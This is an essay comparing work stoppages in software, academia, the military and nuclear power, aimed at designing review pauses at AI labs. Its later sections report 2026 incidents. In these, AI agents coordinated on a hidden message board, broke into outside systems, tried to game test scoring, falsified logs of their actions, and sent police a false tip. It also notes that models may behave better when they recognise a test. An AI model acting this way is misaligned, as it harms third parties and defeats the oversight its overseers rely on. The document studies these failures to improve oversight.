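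Google engineers Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, call a freeze a last resort. They suggest other remedies, such as raising the share of a team's work devoted to reliability from 5% to 50% until the service recovers. They warn that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes build up and a series of broken releases afterwards is almost inevitable. When Google freezes a service for Black Friday or New Year, they expect an unusually large number of failures the following week.

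For features that cannot wait, Hilton and colleagues propose a "silver bullet", a limited right for product managers to override the freeze. Using it counts as a failure and requires a postmortem. A lab could adopt this almost unchanged for a team that is four days from finishing an important run and wants to postpone the stop. The team could have its four days, but its managers would have to explain to the rest of the lab how the team came to need them, and could not ask again for a year.

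### Basecamp's cool-down

The software company Basecamp, now called 37signals, has the practice that looks most like a scheduled reflection period. In its "Shape Up" method, teams build for six weeks and then have a two-week cool-down with no scheduled work. Basecamp explains that the end of a cycle is the worst time to plan, because everyone is busy finishing projects and making last-minute decisions. During the cool-down, programmers and designers work on whatever they like, and many fix bugs that have bothered them. Senior managers meet for an hour or two to choose the next cycle's projects. Once a year, usually around the holidays, the company also spends a whole cycle fixing bugs.

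A cool-down takes a quarter of every eight-week round, compared with about a tenth in the specimen schedule for a lab. The company can spend that much time on cool-downs partly because it is strict about the other six weeks. Nobody may pull a team away for other work except in a real crisis, and a project that isn't finished on time gets no extension by default. Its managers must propose it again, usually in a different form. That rule makes the end date more credible to staff than a promise to stop "when the run is done" would be.

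However, the freedom that makes a cool-down pleasant would defeat the purpose of a reflection period. Programmers are free to use the time to explore new ideas, which in an AI lab would often be capability work, and nobody has to write a retrospective. Bailey (2023), who works at 37signals, describes the cool-down as a chance to slow down and reflect, and Parabol's *#431 Cool Down* (2025) describes another company using its fortnight for postponed tasks and planning. These accounts show that a small firm can keep up regular pauses and that its staff like them, but they give little evidence about whether its software improves as a result.

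### The Windows security push

In the summer and autumn of 2001, the computer worms Code Red and Nimda attacked Microsoft's software. Later that year, a Microsoft team of one to two thousand people stopped everything except security work until it was satisfied with its product. Managers then planned the same pause for Windows. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described these events to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

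Staff drew up a schedule in December and spent January preparing. They wrote training materials and built a database in which an individual developer would sign off on each file in Windows. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 colleagues, using a room that held 950. On February 1 everyone stopped normal development. They began with threat models, working out what an attacker might want and how to reach it. They also reviewed code, attacked the product themselves and looked for features to restrict. By the end of March they had changed parts of the design and understood what else they needed to do. They made most of the remaining repairs after normal development resumed.

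Microsoft's accounts of the scale differ. The earliest figures are in a July 2002 email to customers from Bill Gates, its chairman, archived on the mailing list of KCLUG (2002), a Linux users' group. Gates wrote that Microsoft had put the work of more than 8,500 engineers on hold, and that this was expected to last 30 days but took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. By January 2003, a Microsoft vice-president gave figures of 10 weeks, $200 million and about 11,000 trained engineers, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003*. Microsoft (2003) also gave 10 weeks and more than 11,000 Windows engineers.

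Some of the gap is probably because the counts include different things. The later figures may cover the training week and other teams, several of which held their own pauses of one to two months between March and July. Gates's figures fit Lipner's dates for Windows, so they are safer to use. They work out to a cost of roughly $12,000 per engineer.

Microsoft reported that half of the bugs its staff identified were found through threat modelling. To make Windows Server 2003 safer before its release, the teams also removed a device-discovery feature that a server did not need, and set more than 20 services to be off or to run with reduced privileges by default.

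Windows Server 2003, the product that followed, had far fewer serious flaws than Windows 2000 Server. Microsoft issued 9 security bulletins rated "critical" or "important" for it in its first 320 days on the market, against 40 for the older product over the same length of time. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives counts of 24 and 62, a smaller but still large fall. The improvement cannot all be credited to the stop, because Microsoft also added a further security review before release and the two products differed in other ways.

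USENIX's *Musings* (2020) judges the shutdown much more harshly, saying "It didn't work." Some things improved and the worms slowed down, but users still had to install patches frequently. This is a fair objection to the expectation that the push would make Windows secure, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that thousands of people who stop and look will find faults that ordinary development has missed.

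### What replaced the push

Microsoft did not make the two-month stop a regular event. *The business world owes a lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (TechSpective, 2014) recounts that Matt Thomlinson, who later became Microsoft's vice-president of security, had worried from the start that the process was not automated, consistent, repeatable or scalable. The push also began late, when customers were already using a trial version of Windows Server 2003 and design flaws were expensive to fix.

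In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) wrote that the pushes had squeezed activities that belonged throughout development into a short time. The new process spreads them out. A security adviser joins each product team at the planning stage. The team makes its threat models during design, when a bad idea is still easy to abandon. While writing code, developers run automatic scanners and feed the program malformed input to see what breaks. Two to six months before the product is complete, a security team independent of the developers does a final review. Engineers also repeat their security training every year. The process became mandatory for nearly all of Microsoft's products on July 1, 2004, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

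As part of the final review, reviewers re-examine bugs that someone first classed as security problems and later decided were harmless, to check that the later decision was right. This check would have been useful to NASA before the Challenger launch. An AI lab could re-examine every alarming result that its staff have explained away since the last pause.

The new process also kept the security push as one of its stages. The first push came late in development because Windows was already at that point. Lipner and Howard came to think this timing had advantages, because reviewers at that stage see the finished version, including old code that nobody has touched for years and that a review of recent changes would miss. They also found that a push taught people more than classes alone, because everyone in the group was concentrating on security together. This is some of the better evidence for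 stopping whole teams at once, although it rests on the opinions of the people who ran the process.

### Do slower releases improve quality?

If freezes help because they give people more time, slower releases should help too. The developers of the Firefox web browser created a natural test of this in 2011, when they moved from about one major release a year to one every six weeks. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) compared crash reports and bug records before and after the change.

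After adjusting for the time between releases, the study found a negligible difference in the number of bugs that users reported after a release. Developers fixed bugs faster under the rapid release system but fixed a smaller proportion of them, because they deferred harder ones to later versions. The rapid releases also crashed sooner after people started using them. These mixed results come from a single product that changed in other ways over the same period, so they can't settle how release speed affects quality. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, an earlier version of the study, also found that users adopted the rapid releases faster, which helped security because fewer of them were left running old versions with known holes.

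Under its rapid release schedule, Firefox came out every six weeks, but each version was tested for at least 18 weeks. It spent six weeks in each of three test channels, with audiences of about 100,000, then 1 million, then 10 million people. Several versions were being tested at once, so developers never had to stop work for testing.

DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade and favours small, frequent changes. Its surveys have generally found that teams that release often also have fewer failed changes and recover from failures faster. These are correlations, and a well-run team may simply be good at both. But a failure is easier to trace when the release contains only one change. With 100 changes, engineers have 100 possible causes to consider, plus 4,950 pairs of changes that might be harmless separately but harmful together.

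This research is an argument against saving up changes. It doesn't show that a stop is harmful if nobody saves up changes during it, and neither the Firefox study nor DORA's surveys tested a halt like Microsoft's.

### What a lab could copy

Software engineers can freeze a version of their code and restore the previous version if a release goes wrong. An AI lab can do both with a model because it keeps saved copies. But it can't make its researchers forget what they learned in the past month, or undo what a model has already done outside the lab, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

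The difference in knowledge matters most for the design of a stop. A backlog of browser features may make the week after a freeze difficult, but a backlog of ideas for making AI models more capable is what a lab's stop was meant to hold back. Suppose a lab copied Linux and closed only its main training run for 14 days, while researchers and their agents kept testing improvements on small models. The stop would barely delay the lab's progress, and putting two weeks of changes into one run on day 15 would quite possibly make the restart more dangerous. A reflection period avoids most of this by stopping the experiments as well, although people will still have ideas and rivals will still publish theirs.

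Testing is also less conclusive for an AI model than for a browser, because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. A safety review therefore has nothing as reliable as the list of regressions that developers use to guide a Linux release, and a lab should be more cautious about treating two weeks without new problems as a good sign.

Microsoft's methods do apply directly to the environment in which agents train, because it is ordinary software. Staff could begin with a threat model that treats the lab's own agents as the attackers. Then a named engineer could sign off on each tool, password and network route that the agents can reach, as developers did for every file in Windows. An engineer who had to sign off on the shared storage at OpenAI would have had a good chance of finding the agents' message board. The lab could also remove any access that nobody is prepared to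 justify, which takes much less time than making it safe.

Fourteen days is a short time for this work. Microsoft prepared for about two months and planned a 30-day stop, but it needed nearly 60 days and still left many repairs for later. A lab's first stop will probably overrun too if it has to cover everything, so a sensible first review would cover one training environment, with the preparation done beforehand. When the stop ends, engineers should bring changes back a few at a time so they can tell which one caused any new fault.

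The lab should find fewer faults during later stops, because it should have made the checks that worked part of its everyday routine. If it keeps finding serious faults, it should go back to the earlier stage that let them through, as Lipner and Howard advise when a final security test turns up many bugs.

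## Sabbaticals, safety stand-downs and planned outages

Microsoft's two-month stop did not become a regular event, but some stops outside software have recurred for decades. Universities have given professors periodic leave since the nineteenth century, American construction firms have held safety stand-downs every year since 2014, and most nuclear reactors shut down every year or two. The reasons these traditions continue vary widely, as does the evidence that they help.

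### The seventh year

The word "sabbatical" comes from the Hebrew Bible's rule that farmers leave their land unplanted every seventh year. Harvard brought the idea into American universities in 1880, when its president, Charles Eliot, was trying to recruit the Sanskrit scholar Charles Lanman from Johns Hopkins. Professors could take a year's leave on half pay. In 1923 the university added the option of half a year on full pay (The Harvard Crimson, *President Changes Time Honored Sabbatical Rule*, 1923). By 1978 tenured staff qualified after six years and then every seven. Either option costs the university half a year's salary every seven years, or about 7% of the professor's salary over that period, plus the cost of covering the work.

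At first the cost of cover could fall on the professor taking leave. *Light on the hill*, a history of Tufts College, records that the president or department head took over finding replacements only after 1900. Dartmouth's trustees adopted formal rules in 1922, with a standing committee of three faculty members to run the system. Leave was changing from a favour into a benefit that professors could count on when they chose where to work, so a university that abolished it would probably lose professors to universities that kept it.

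Universities can also sustain sabbaticals because only a few people are away at any time. Classes continue, and no rival university gains much from one historian's absence. Not everyone benefits, though. Goltz and Sotirin, summarising research on sabbaticals, describe recommendations to widen access and to monitor department heads, who can act as gatekeepers.

In *Sabbatical Leave*, Davidson, Eden and colleagues (2010) tested how sabbaticals affect the people who take them. They followed staff from ten universities in Israel, New Zealand and the United States, and matched each person on sabbatical with a colleague of the same rank, seniority, sex and department who stayed at work. Both groups answered questionnaires shortly before the leave, in the middle of it, and in the middle of the first semester back.

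While the 129 people were on sabbatical, their average stress score fell from 2.78 to 1.90 and their burnout score from 2.36 to 1.28. Their colleagues' scores hardly changed. After the sabbatical, stress rose to 2.60 and burnout to 2.17, so about four-fifths of the improvement was lost within months. Stress was still slightly lower than before the leave, but burnout was not significantly different.

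The study invited 819 people on sabbatical, and those who answered all three questionnaires may not be typical of that group. The respondents also knew what the researchers were studying. A bigger limitation for this subject is that the questionnaires measured how people felt, not whether they did better research or made fewer mistakes.

Evidence that sabbaticals improve research is weaker. *How academic sabbaticals are used and how they contribute to research* reports interviews with 24 Cambridge academics, who valued the uninterrupted time to think, learn techniques and draw earlier work together. But the researchers found it difficult to detect any effect on publications between 2010 and 2019. *Come from away*, a white paper on short sabbaticals for young medical researchers, cites an institution where 52 sabbaticals were associated with 89 publications. That count doesn't show how many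 papers the same people would have written without a sabbatical.

Davidson and colleagues found that people who detached themselves from their usual work gained more from the leave. Only these people had significantly lower stress and burnout after returning than before leaving. The researchers therefore advise employers to leave people alone while they are on sabbatical. A reflection period is unlikely to rest anyone, because staff spend the fortnight thinking hard about their own work and answering questions about it. A lab that wants both reflection and rest should finish the review first and then give people a proper holiday.

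### The Navy's one-day pause

In a safety stand-down, an organization halts normal operations so that staff can review hazards and procedures. On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, two months after the USS Fitzgerald had collided with a container ship off Japan. The two accidents killed 17 sailors. Within hours of the second collision, Admiral John Richardson, the U.S. Navy's most senior officer, ordered an operational pause across the whole service.

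Even this order did not stop everyone at once, since each command would choose its own day over a couple of weeks, according to WTKR's *US Navy plans 1-day operational pause following warship collisions* (2017). The Pacific Fleet was stricter and required everyone in every command to take part for a full workday by August 28. U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Swift to Fleet* (2017) says crews had to work through difficult scenarios on subjects such as emergency procedures and the rules for avoiding collisions. The fleet's commander, Admiral Scott Swift, warned that continuous operations erode basic skills and can give commands a false sense of readiness.

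Richardson (2017), in *Recent U.S. Navy Incidents at Sea*, told the Senate four weeks later that the pause was complete and had renewed the focus on safety. Most of the measures he listed needed far more than a day. The Navy was inspecting every ship based in Japan, changing routines so that sailors got enough sleep, and requiring the Pacific Fleet's commander to approve any waiver for a ship whose certification had expired. He also described years of pressure to do more with less and to put busy forces on station more often. A day of scenarios could remind a tired crew of the rules but would not relieve their fatigue.

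No one can separate the effect of that day from the effects of the Navy's other changes. It is also unclear whether the larger reforms lasted. Cordle, a retired captain who helped investigate later mishaps, writes in *We are at Risk of Forgetting the Lessons of the 2017 Collisions* that the Navy marked all 112 recommended corrective actions as complete within about three years. He points to a new series of serious accidents and to vacancies in both of the surface force's posts for human factors, the study of how fatigue and design affect mistakes. He wants the Navy to ask whether the actions worked instead of whether it has completed them.

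The US Air Force held a one-day safety stand-down in 2018. Its units concluded that the pace of operations, stress and a reluctance to say no had weakened safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Safety First*. Commanders began to discuss leaving gaps in pilots' schedules. Then the defense secretary demanded that the share of fighter aircraft ready to fly reach 80% as soon as possible. The F-22's share had been 49% in 2017. The units may have identified the causes correctly, but they had no control over the readiness target.

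### How long does caution last?

Navy commands can schedule safety stand-downs rather than wait for a disaster. A training manual reproduced by Navy Advancement advises each command to hold at least one a year. The Naval Safety Center's *The Half-Life of “Scared”* (2019) recommends safety training every 90 days. The center's analysts modelled 15 years of mishaps and found that a similar mishap followed after an average of 193 days. Only 0.4% of the simulated repeats came within 90 days. The center took this to mean that crews stay frightened, and therefore careful, for about three months.

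That number would be useful to anyone setting a schedule, but it is less reliable than it looks. An average gap of 193 days means only that such mishaps happened about twice a year, which could be true whether or not people's fear faded. The 0.4% depends on the shape of the model. About two-thirds of the simulated gaps lay between 154 and 232 days, and a bell curve with that spread puts 0.4% of gaps below 90 days. If mishaps instead struck at random, at the same average rate, about 37% would come within 90 days of the last one. The published figures describe simulated gaps, so they don't show which pattern real ships follow. Caution surely fades after an accident, but the case for choosing 90 days over 120 is weak.

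### What stand-downs achieve

There is little evidence that stand-downs prevent accidents, partly because serious military accidents are rare. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996) reported that the services' statisticians said the low number of severe flight mishaps made it hard to link them to any cause. Frontier labs would have the same difficulty because they would have even fewer incidents to study.

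Hospitals have more frequent accidents to count. *Use of Safety Stand-Down Initiatives to Reduce Hospital Harm Events* describes a nine-week effort to reduce inpatient falls. Staff extended remote video monitoring to all high-risk patients, and pharmacists reviewed the cases of patients taking many medicines. Falls dropped by 20.4%, from 371 in the 12 months before to 221 in the nine months after. Falls that caused harm did not drop. The hospital had been short of staff after the pandemic, so some improvement might have happened anyway. If the effort did work, the monitoring and medicine reviews were probably the reason, since they continued to affect patients after the meetings ended.

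The yearly construction stand-down is much larger. Employers choose a day to pause work and talk about falls, inspect equipment or demonstrate harnesses. Taking part is voluntary, and participating firms can register for a certificate. The *2025 Safety Stand-Down Evaluation Report* (Greenberg, 2026) counted 2,286 registered events in 2025, which reached 301,038 workers. That was the lowest turnout in any year with reliable data, and events were down 43% from the year before. In 2015 the stand-down reached more than a million workers. Some firms take part without registering, so the true numbers are higher, and part of the decline may be because fewer participating firms registered.

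Participants like the stand-down, and about three-quarters of those registering in 2025 had taken part before. But the organisers measure turnout and satisfaction, not injuries. The federal safety agency, OSHA, once listed a drop in fatal falls from 366 to 320 among the signs of "tremendous success". Over a longer period, Greenberg notes, deaths from falls to a lower level rose by 52.7% between 2011 and 2022. Much of that rise came from a larger workforce, since the death rate rose by 13.3%. The figures also start three years before the first stand-down. They can't show that the event failed, but they give no reason to think that it worked.

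A clearer weakness is that the safety stand-down still had limited reach among small employers, as Greenberg found. About 70% of fatal falls happen at firms with ten or fewer employees, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. A voluntary stop mostly attracts firms that already care about safety, and the same would probably be true among AI labs.

### When a reactor has to stop

Refueling outages at nuclear plants are the most reliable of these stops because they are physically necessary. Operators have to shut down light-water reactors, the most common kind, to refuel them. Every 12 to 24 months, they open the reactor's pressure vessel and replace roughly a third of the fuel. They choose the date, usually in spring or autumn when people use less electricity, but they cannot put it off indefinitely because the fuel runs down. A 30-day outage every 18 months takes up about 5.5% of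 the time.

Operators use the outage for work that is impossible or dangerous at full power, such as inspecting welds and the thin tubes of the steam generators. Some of this work is mandatory. In the United States, each plant's licence sets how often the operator must test its safety equipment, and many of those intervals match the refuelling cycle. Government inspectors are stationed at American plants, and the operator may normally restart once the plant meets its licence conditions. A British operator needs the regulator's consent to restart after a periodic shutdown.

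A nuclear reactor has to stop for refuelling, but the length of the stop can vary. American operators have cut the average refuelling outage from around three months in 1990 to about one, partly by planning better and doing more maintenance while the reactor runs. Shorter outages save a great deal of money and are not necessarily less safe, but a lab that schedules pauses should expect the same pressure to shorten them.

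The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows both the value of a planned outage and the danger of waiting for one. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected that nozzles in the reactor's lid might be cracked, and prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December. The operator wanted to wait for its refuelling outage in the spring, and the two sides agreed on mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. During earlier outages, staff had seen acid deposits on the lid and had not removed all of them.

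Nuclear plants also undergo a separate, deeper periodic safety review, usually every ten years, to determine whether they are fit to run for another decade. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2013 guide lists 14 subjects for the review, including the physical condition of equipment, ageing, accident analysis, lessons from other plants, safety culture and emergency planning. Reviewers compare the plant with current standards as well as those it was built to meet, which guards against the mistake NASA's reviewers made with the shuttle's O-rings.

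European Union law requires a safety review of each nuclear plant at least every ten years. The operator conducts the review, which can take several years, and the regulator decides whether the plant may keep operating and what the operator must improve. The United States, which has more reactors than any other country, does not require these reviews. It relies on continuous oversight and a further examination when an operator applies to extend a 40-year licence.

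In either system, the reactor can keep running while analysts study most of these questions. Operators shut it down for inspections that require it to be cold and open. An AI lab could divide its review in the same way. Staff can write up old training runs or reassess a safety framework while research continues, but checking every permission in the environment where agents train would more likely require a pause.

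### OpenAI's week of rest

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave its staff a week off after a period in which many had worked 80 hours a week. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* described the whole company as closed, but Firstpost's *Amid Meta moves, ChatGPT maker OpenAI says it's shutting down operations* reported that executives would keep working. The reports describe staff taking leave but not a halt to training runs.

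Meta was hiring OpenAI's researchers at the time with very large offers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff on June 28 that it felt as if someone had broken into their home, according to *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025). In a message that Wired obtained and Futurism quoted, another research leader warned that "Meta knows we’re taking this week to recharge" and would use the break to press people to decide quickly and alone. Neither company answered Wired's request for comment, according to TechRepublic's *‘Not Sitting Idly By’*.

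The leader worried about losing staff, and did not claim that Meta would overtake OpenAI's research in a week. It is unclear whether anyone left OpenAI because of the break, since Meta had begun hiring its staff beforehand. The risk of losing staff should be smaller during a reflection period, because researchers would be at work together and could talk to colleagues and managers. But if a lab publishes its schedule, rivals can still plan around the dates.

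### What keeps a stop alive

| Case | Share of time stopped | Everyone at once? | Who enforces it | Why it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic sabbatical | 7–14% of each person's time | No | The university, under its leave rules | Staff value it; others cover the work |
| Navy pause, 2017 | One day | No; commands chose their days | Senior commanders | A one-off order after deaths |
| Construction stand-down | About 0.4% of the working year for a full day | Within a site, often | Nobody | Cheap, popular and flexible |
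| Refuelling outage | About 4–8% | The reactor stops; staff are busier than usual | Physics, then the regulator | The fuel runs down |
| Periodic safety review | Usually none | No | The regulator | The operator needs approval to continue |
| OpenAI's rest week | About 2% of 2025 | Most staff | Management | A single event |

None of these cases combines a long stop, everyone stopping together and purely voluntary enforcement. Sabbaticals take up a share of people's time comparable to the 10.4% in the specimen schedule, but the university stays open. Construction sites can stop together by choice, but rarely for more than a day. Reactor operators accept a month-long outage because they have no alternative. Basecamp's cool-down comes closest, though it leaves programmers free to build new things.

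### Could a lab rotate its staff instead?

Sabbaticals are durable because staff take them in rotation, and reflection periods could work the same way. On the specimen schedule, a lab could divide its staff into nine or ten groups and take one group off capability work every fortnight. This would leave fewer chips idle, remove the common deadline that teams rush to meet, and give rivals no single week to exploit.

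Whole teams would have to take their reflection periods together, because a review often needs several people who built different parts of a system. If three engineers were each away for a random tenth of the year, all three would be away at the same time only about 0.1% of the time.

Rotation may even be better than a full stop for documentation, because in a full stop nobody takes over anyone else's work, so incomplete instructions can look finished. American bank regulators have long advised banks to keep staff in sensitive posts away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Someone else does their job during that time, which tends to expose any fraud that depends on daily concealment. A lab could use the same method to find honest mistakes. For example, the engineer responsible for a training environment could hand it to a colleague for two weeks, with written instructions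 and no phone calls. The colleague might be unable to run it, which would show that the instructions are incomplete, or might find shared storage that nobody can explain, which would be worth investigating.

Rotation works much worse for inspecting anything that several teams share. While one team reviews the agents' permissions, another can change them. One team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board months before the company understood what it was, and reviewing teams one at a time could again fail to connect what different teams have seen.

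Having a tenth of the staff away would also hardly slow capability work. If every agent kept running, total hours would fall by only about 2.5% at OpenAI's August ratio of agent hours to human hours, and most researchers would still be there to direct the agents.

A lab that mainly wants better reviews could combine the two by rotating teams through the year and closing the shared training environment for three days in each 134-day cycle. Staff could then inspect the environment while nothing inside is changing, as operators inspect a reactor during a planned outage. The closures would take up about 2% of the year. Three days would be enough only if staff had prepared the inspection beforehand, and the lab would need to keep the environment closed if they found a serious fault. A lab that also wants to slow capability work would still need the full stop.

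## Post-incident reviews and what makes them work

A lab that closes its training environment for three days needs a way to work out what happened inside it. The best-developed methods come from post-incident reviews, structured inquiries into what went wrong, why, and what should change. Air accident investigators and software engineers have refined these methods for decades. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to apply them to their own AI agents, and Anthropic's first diagnosis held up for less than six weeks.

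### How a good review runs

Reviewers start by building a timeline from records made at the time, because memories change once people know the outcome. The timeline should show what happened and what each person knew at each point. The reviewers then look for contributing causes, and there are usually several. If an engineer mistyped a command, the reviewers also ask why the system accepted it and why nobody noticed for an hour. For each cause worth fixing, they set an action with a named owner, a due date and a test of whether it is finished. Months later, somebody checks that the owner completed the action and that it worked.

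*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how Google's engineers run postmortems. They decide in advance which events require one, such as any loss of data, or a failure that a person noticed before the monitoring system detected it. The postmortem's writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, partly because people who expect punishment hide things and reviewers then repair the wrong fault. Google's sample postmortem also lists where the team got lucky.

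In the 1970s, Congress made the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, independent of the Department of Transportation, because investigators often have to examine how the department's own aviation regulator did its job. Airlines, manufacturers and unions lend experts to help establish the facts, but the board's staff write the analysis. The board names a probable cause without assigning legal blame, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a final one after a year or two.

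Follow-up is the weakest stage even here, because the board can recommend changes but not order them. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for systems that stop a train automatically before a crash. American railroads finished installing them in December 2020.

### What trials of debriefs found

Controlled trials of accident investigations are hard to run, but psychologists have run many trials of debriefs, in which people discuss a task soon after finishing it. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs raised performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. The paper calls this an improvement of about 25%, meaning that the average person who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who had none, rather than the 50% expected if debriefs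 had no effect.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. It found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations, which varied with the design of the review and the kind of task.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a meeting after a task as a debrief only if the participants took an active part, the aim was learning rather than appraisal, the discussion covered specific events, and people drew on more than one source of information. Debriefs helped more when the participants, the topic and the performance measured matched, as when a whole team discussed its teamwork and researchers then measured the team's performance. A facilitator and a set structure also seemed to help.

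These samples averaged only 46 people, and many participants were trainees who soon attempted a similar task and received a score for it. A team that debriefs after every RL training run and writes down what it expects from the next is in a fairly similar position, but a lab with thousands of employees trying to prevent an accident that may happen once, if ever, is in a very different one. A debrief typically took less than an hour, and the trials did not require an organisation to halt its other work. The trials are therefore much stronger evidence for short, frequent reviews by the people who did the work than for a large review every four months.

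### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in back to May 12, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. An internal team noticed the message board in late May and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 4, heavy agent activity brought down the internal service that hosted the board. Security staff opened an incident the next day. They closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the board.

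The leaders of that response did not know the board existed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 agents had made a new board. Over the following days, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and then into more of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A security alert led OpenAI to the agents three days later.

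OpenAI had already responded to one incident before the serious one. Staff repaired what had broken, but nobody connected the incident with what colleagues had seen in May. They might have made the connection with a timeline that went back six weeks and included other teams' observations.

OpenAI's later review found several contributing causes. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Agents accepted goals from one another too readily, and they rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The company also had not used its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

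OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken. It has written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These changes respond to the causes, but OpenAI's public summary doesn't name who is responsible for each one and gives few dates. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

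### What METR could and could not examine

The three outside investigators from METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill the gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. This was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models.

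Their investigation changed the public picture of the attack. People had believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked more than to steal the answers. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that is trying to get an impossible task marked as solved.

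Agents have looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A lab that relies on logs for its retrospectives therefore has to keep agents from falsifying them.

METR had less independence than the NTSB, which does not need an invitation to investigate. OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where its text notes otherwise. METR's investigators acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders.

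As a result, METR's report explains the agents' behaviour much better than OpenAI's does. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the security company CrowdStrike with validating key findings and helping to identify changes to procedures, but OpenAI had engaged CrowdStrike as an adviser. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of why the warning from May went astray, and the company was still reviewing the question when it published.

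### Anthropic revises its diagnosis

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching them for similar behaviour. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

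At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment one. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, so they supposedly mistook real targets for simulated ones. Citing "a blameless postmortem culture", Anthropic approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible, even though an outside partner had built the environment. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped after concluding that its target was real.

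On September 9 Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation after its researchers edited the evidence shown to the models and re-ran them from chosen points in the transcripts. Air accident investigators cannot do this with a flight crew. One model, Claude Mythos 5, changed its behaviour little when given clearer hints that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped in the original incident carried on in most of the re-runs, so its restraint may have been luck.

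Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also admits that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Blameless interviews work in reviews of human error because people with nothing to fear will mostly explain what they were thinking. But a model's explanation may be wrong for reasons unrelated to fear, so reviewers have to test it. The same problem affected Anthropic's monitoring, where the model's reasoning led one new monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

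The first internal search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe.

METR's investigation of Anthropic has broader terms than its work at OpenAI. It runs for an initial eight weeks, can include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic has meanwhile added monitors that can block an agent's action before it happens. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also asks outside testers to state what a model may attack, check that the environment is sealed, and confirm that each task has a solution.

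In a separate case, an outside government body, the UK AI Security Institute, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. The actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside an independent report. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in such tests, and has since changed that practice.

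### The false police tip

On July 18, in a test that had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a message claiming it might have information about a case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade actions such as logging in and making purchases but "did not rule out form submissions".

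The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police first learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after the event. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

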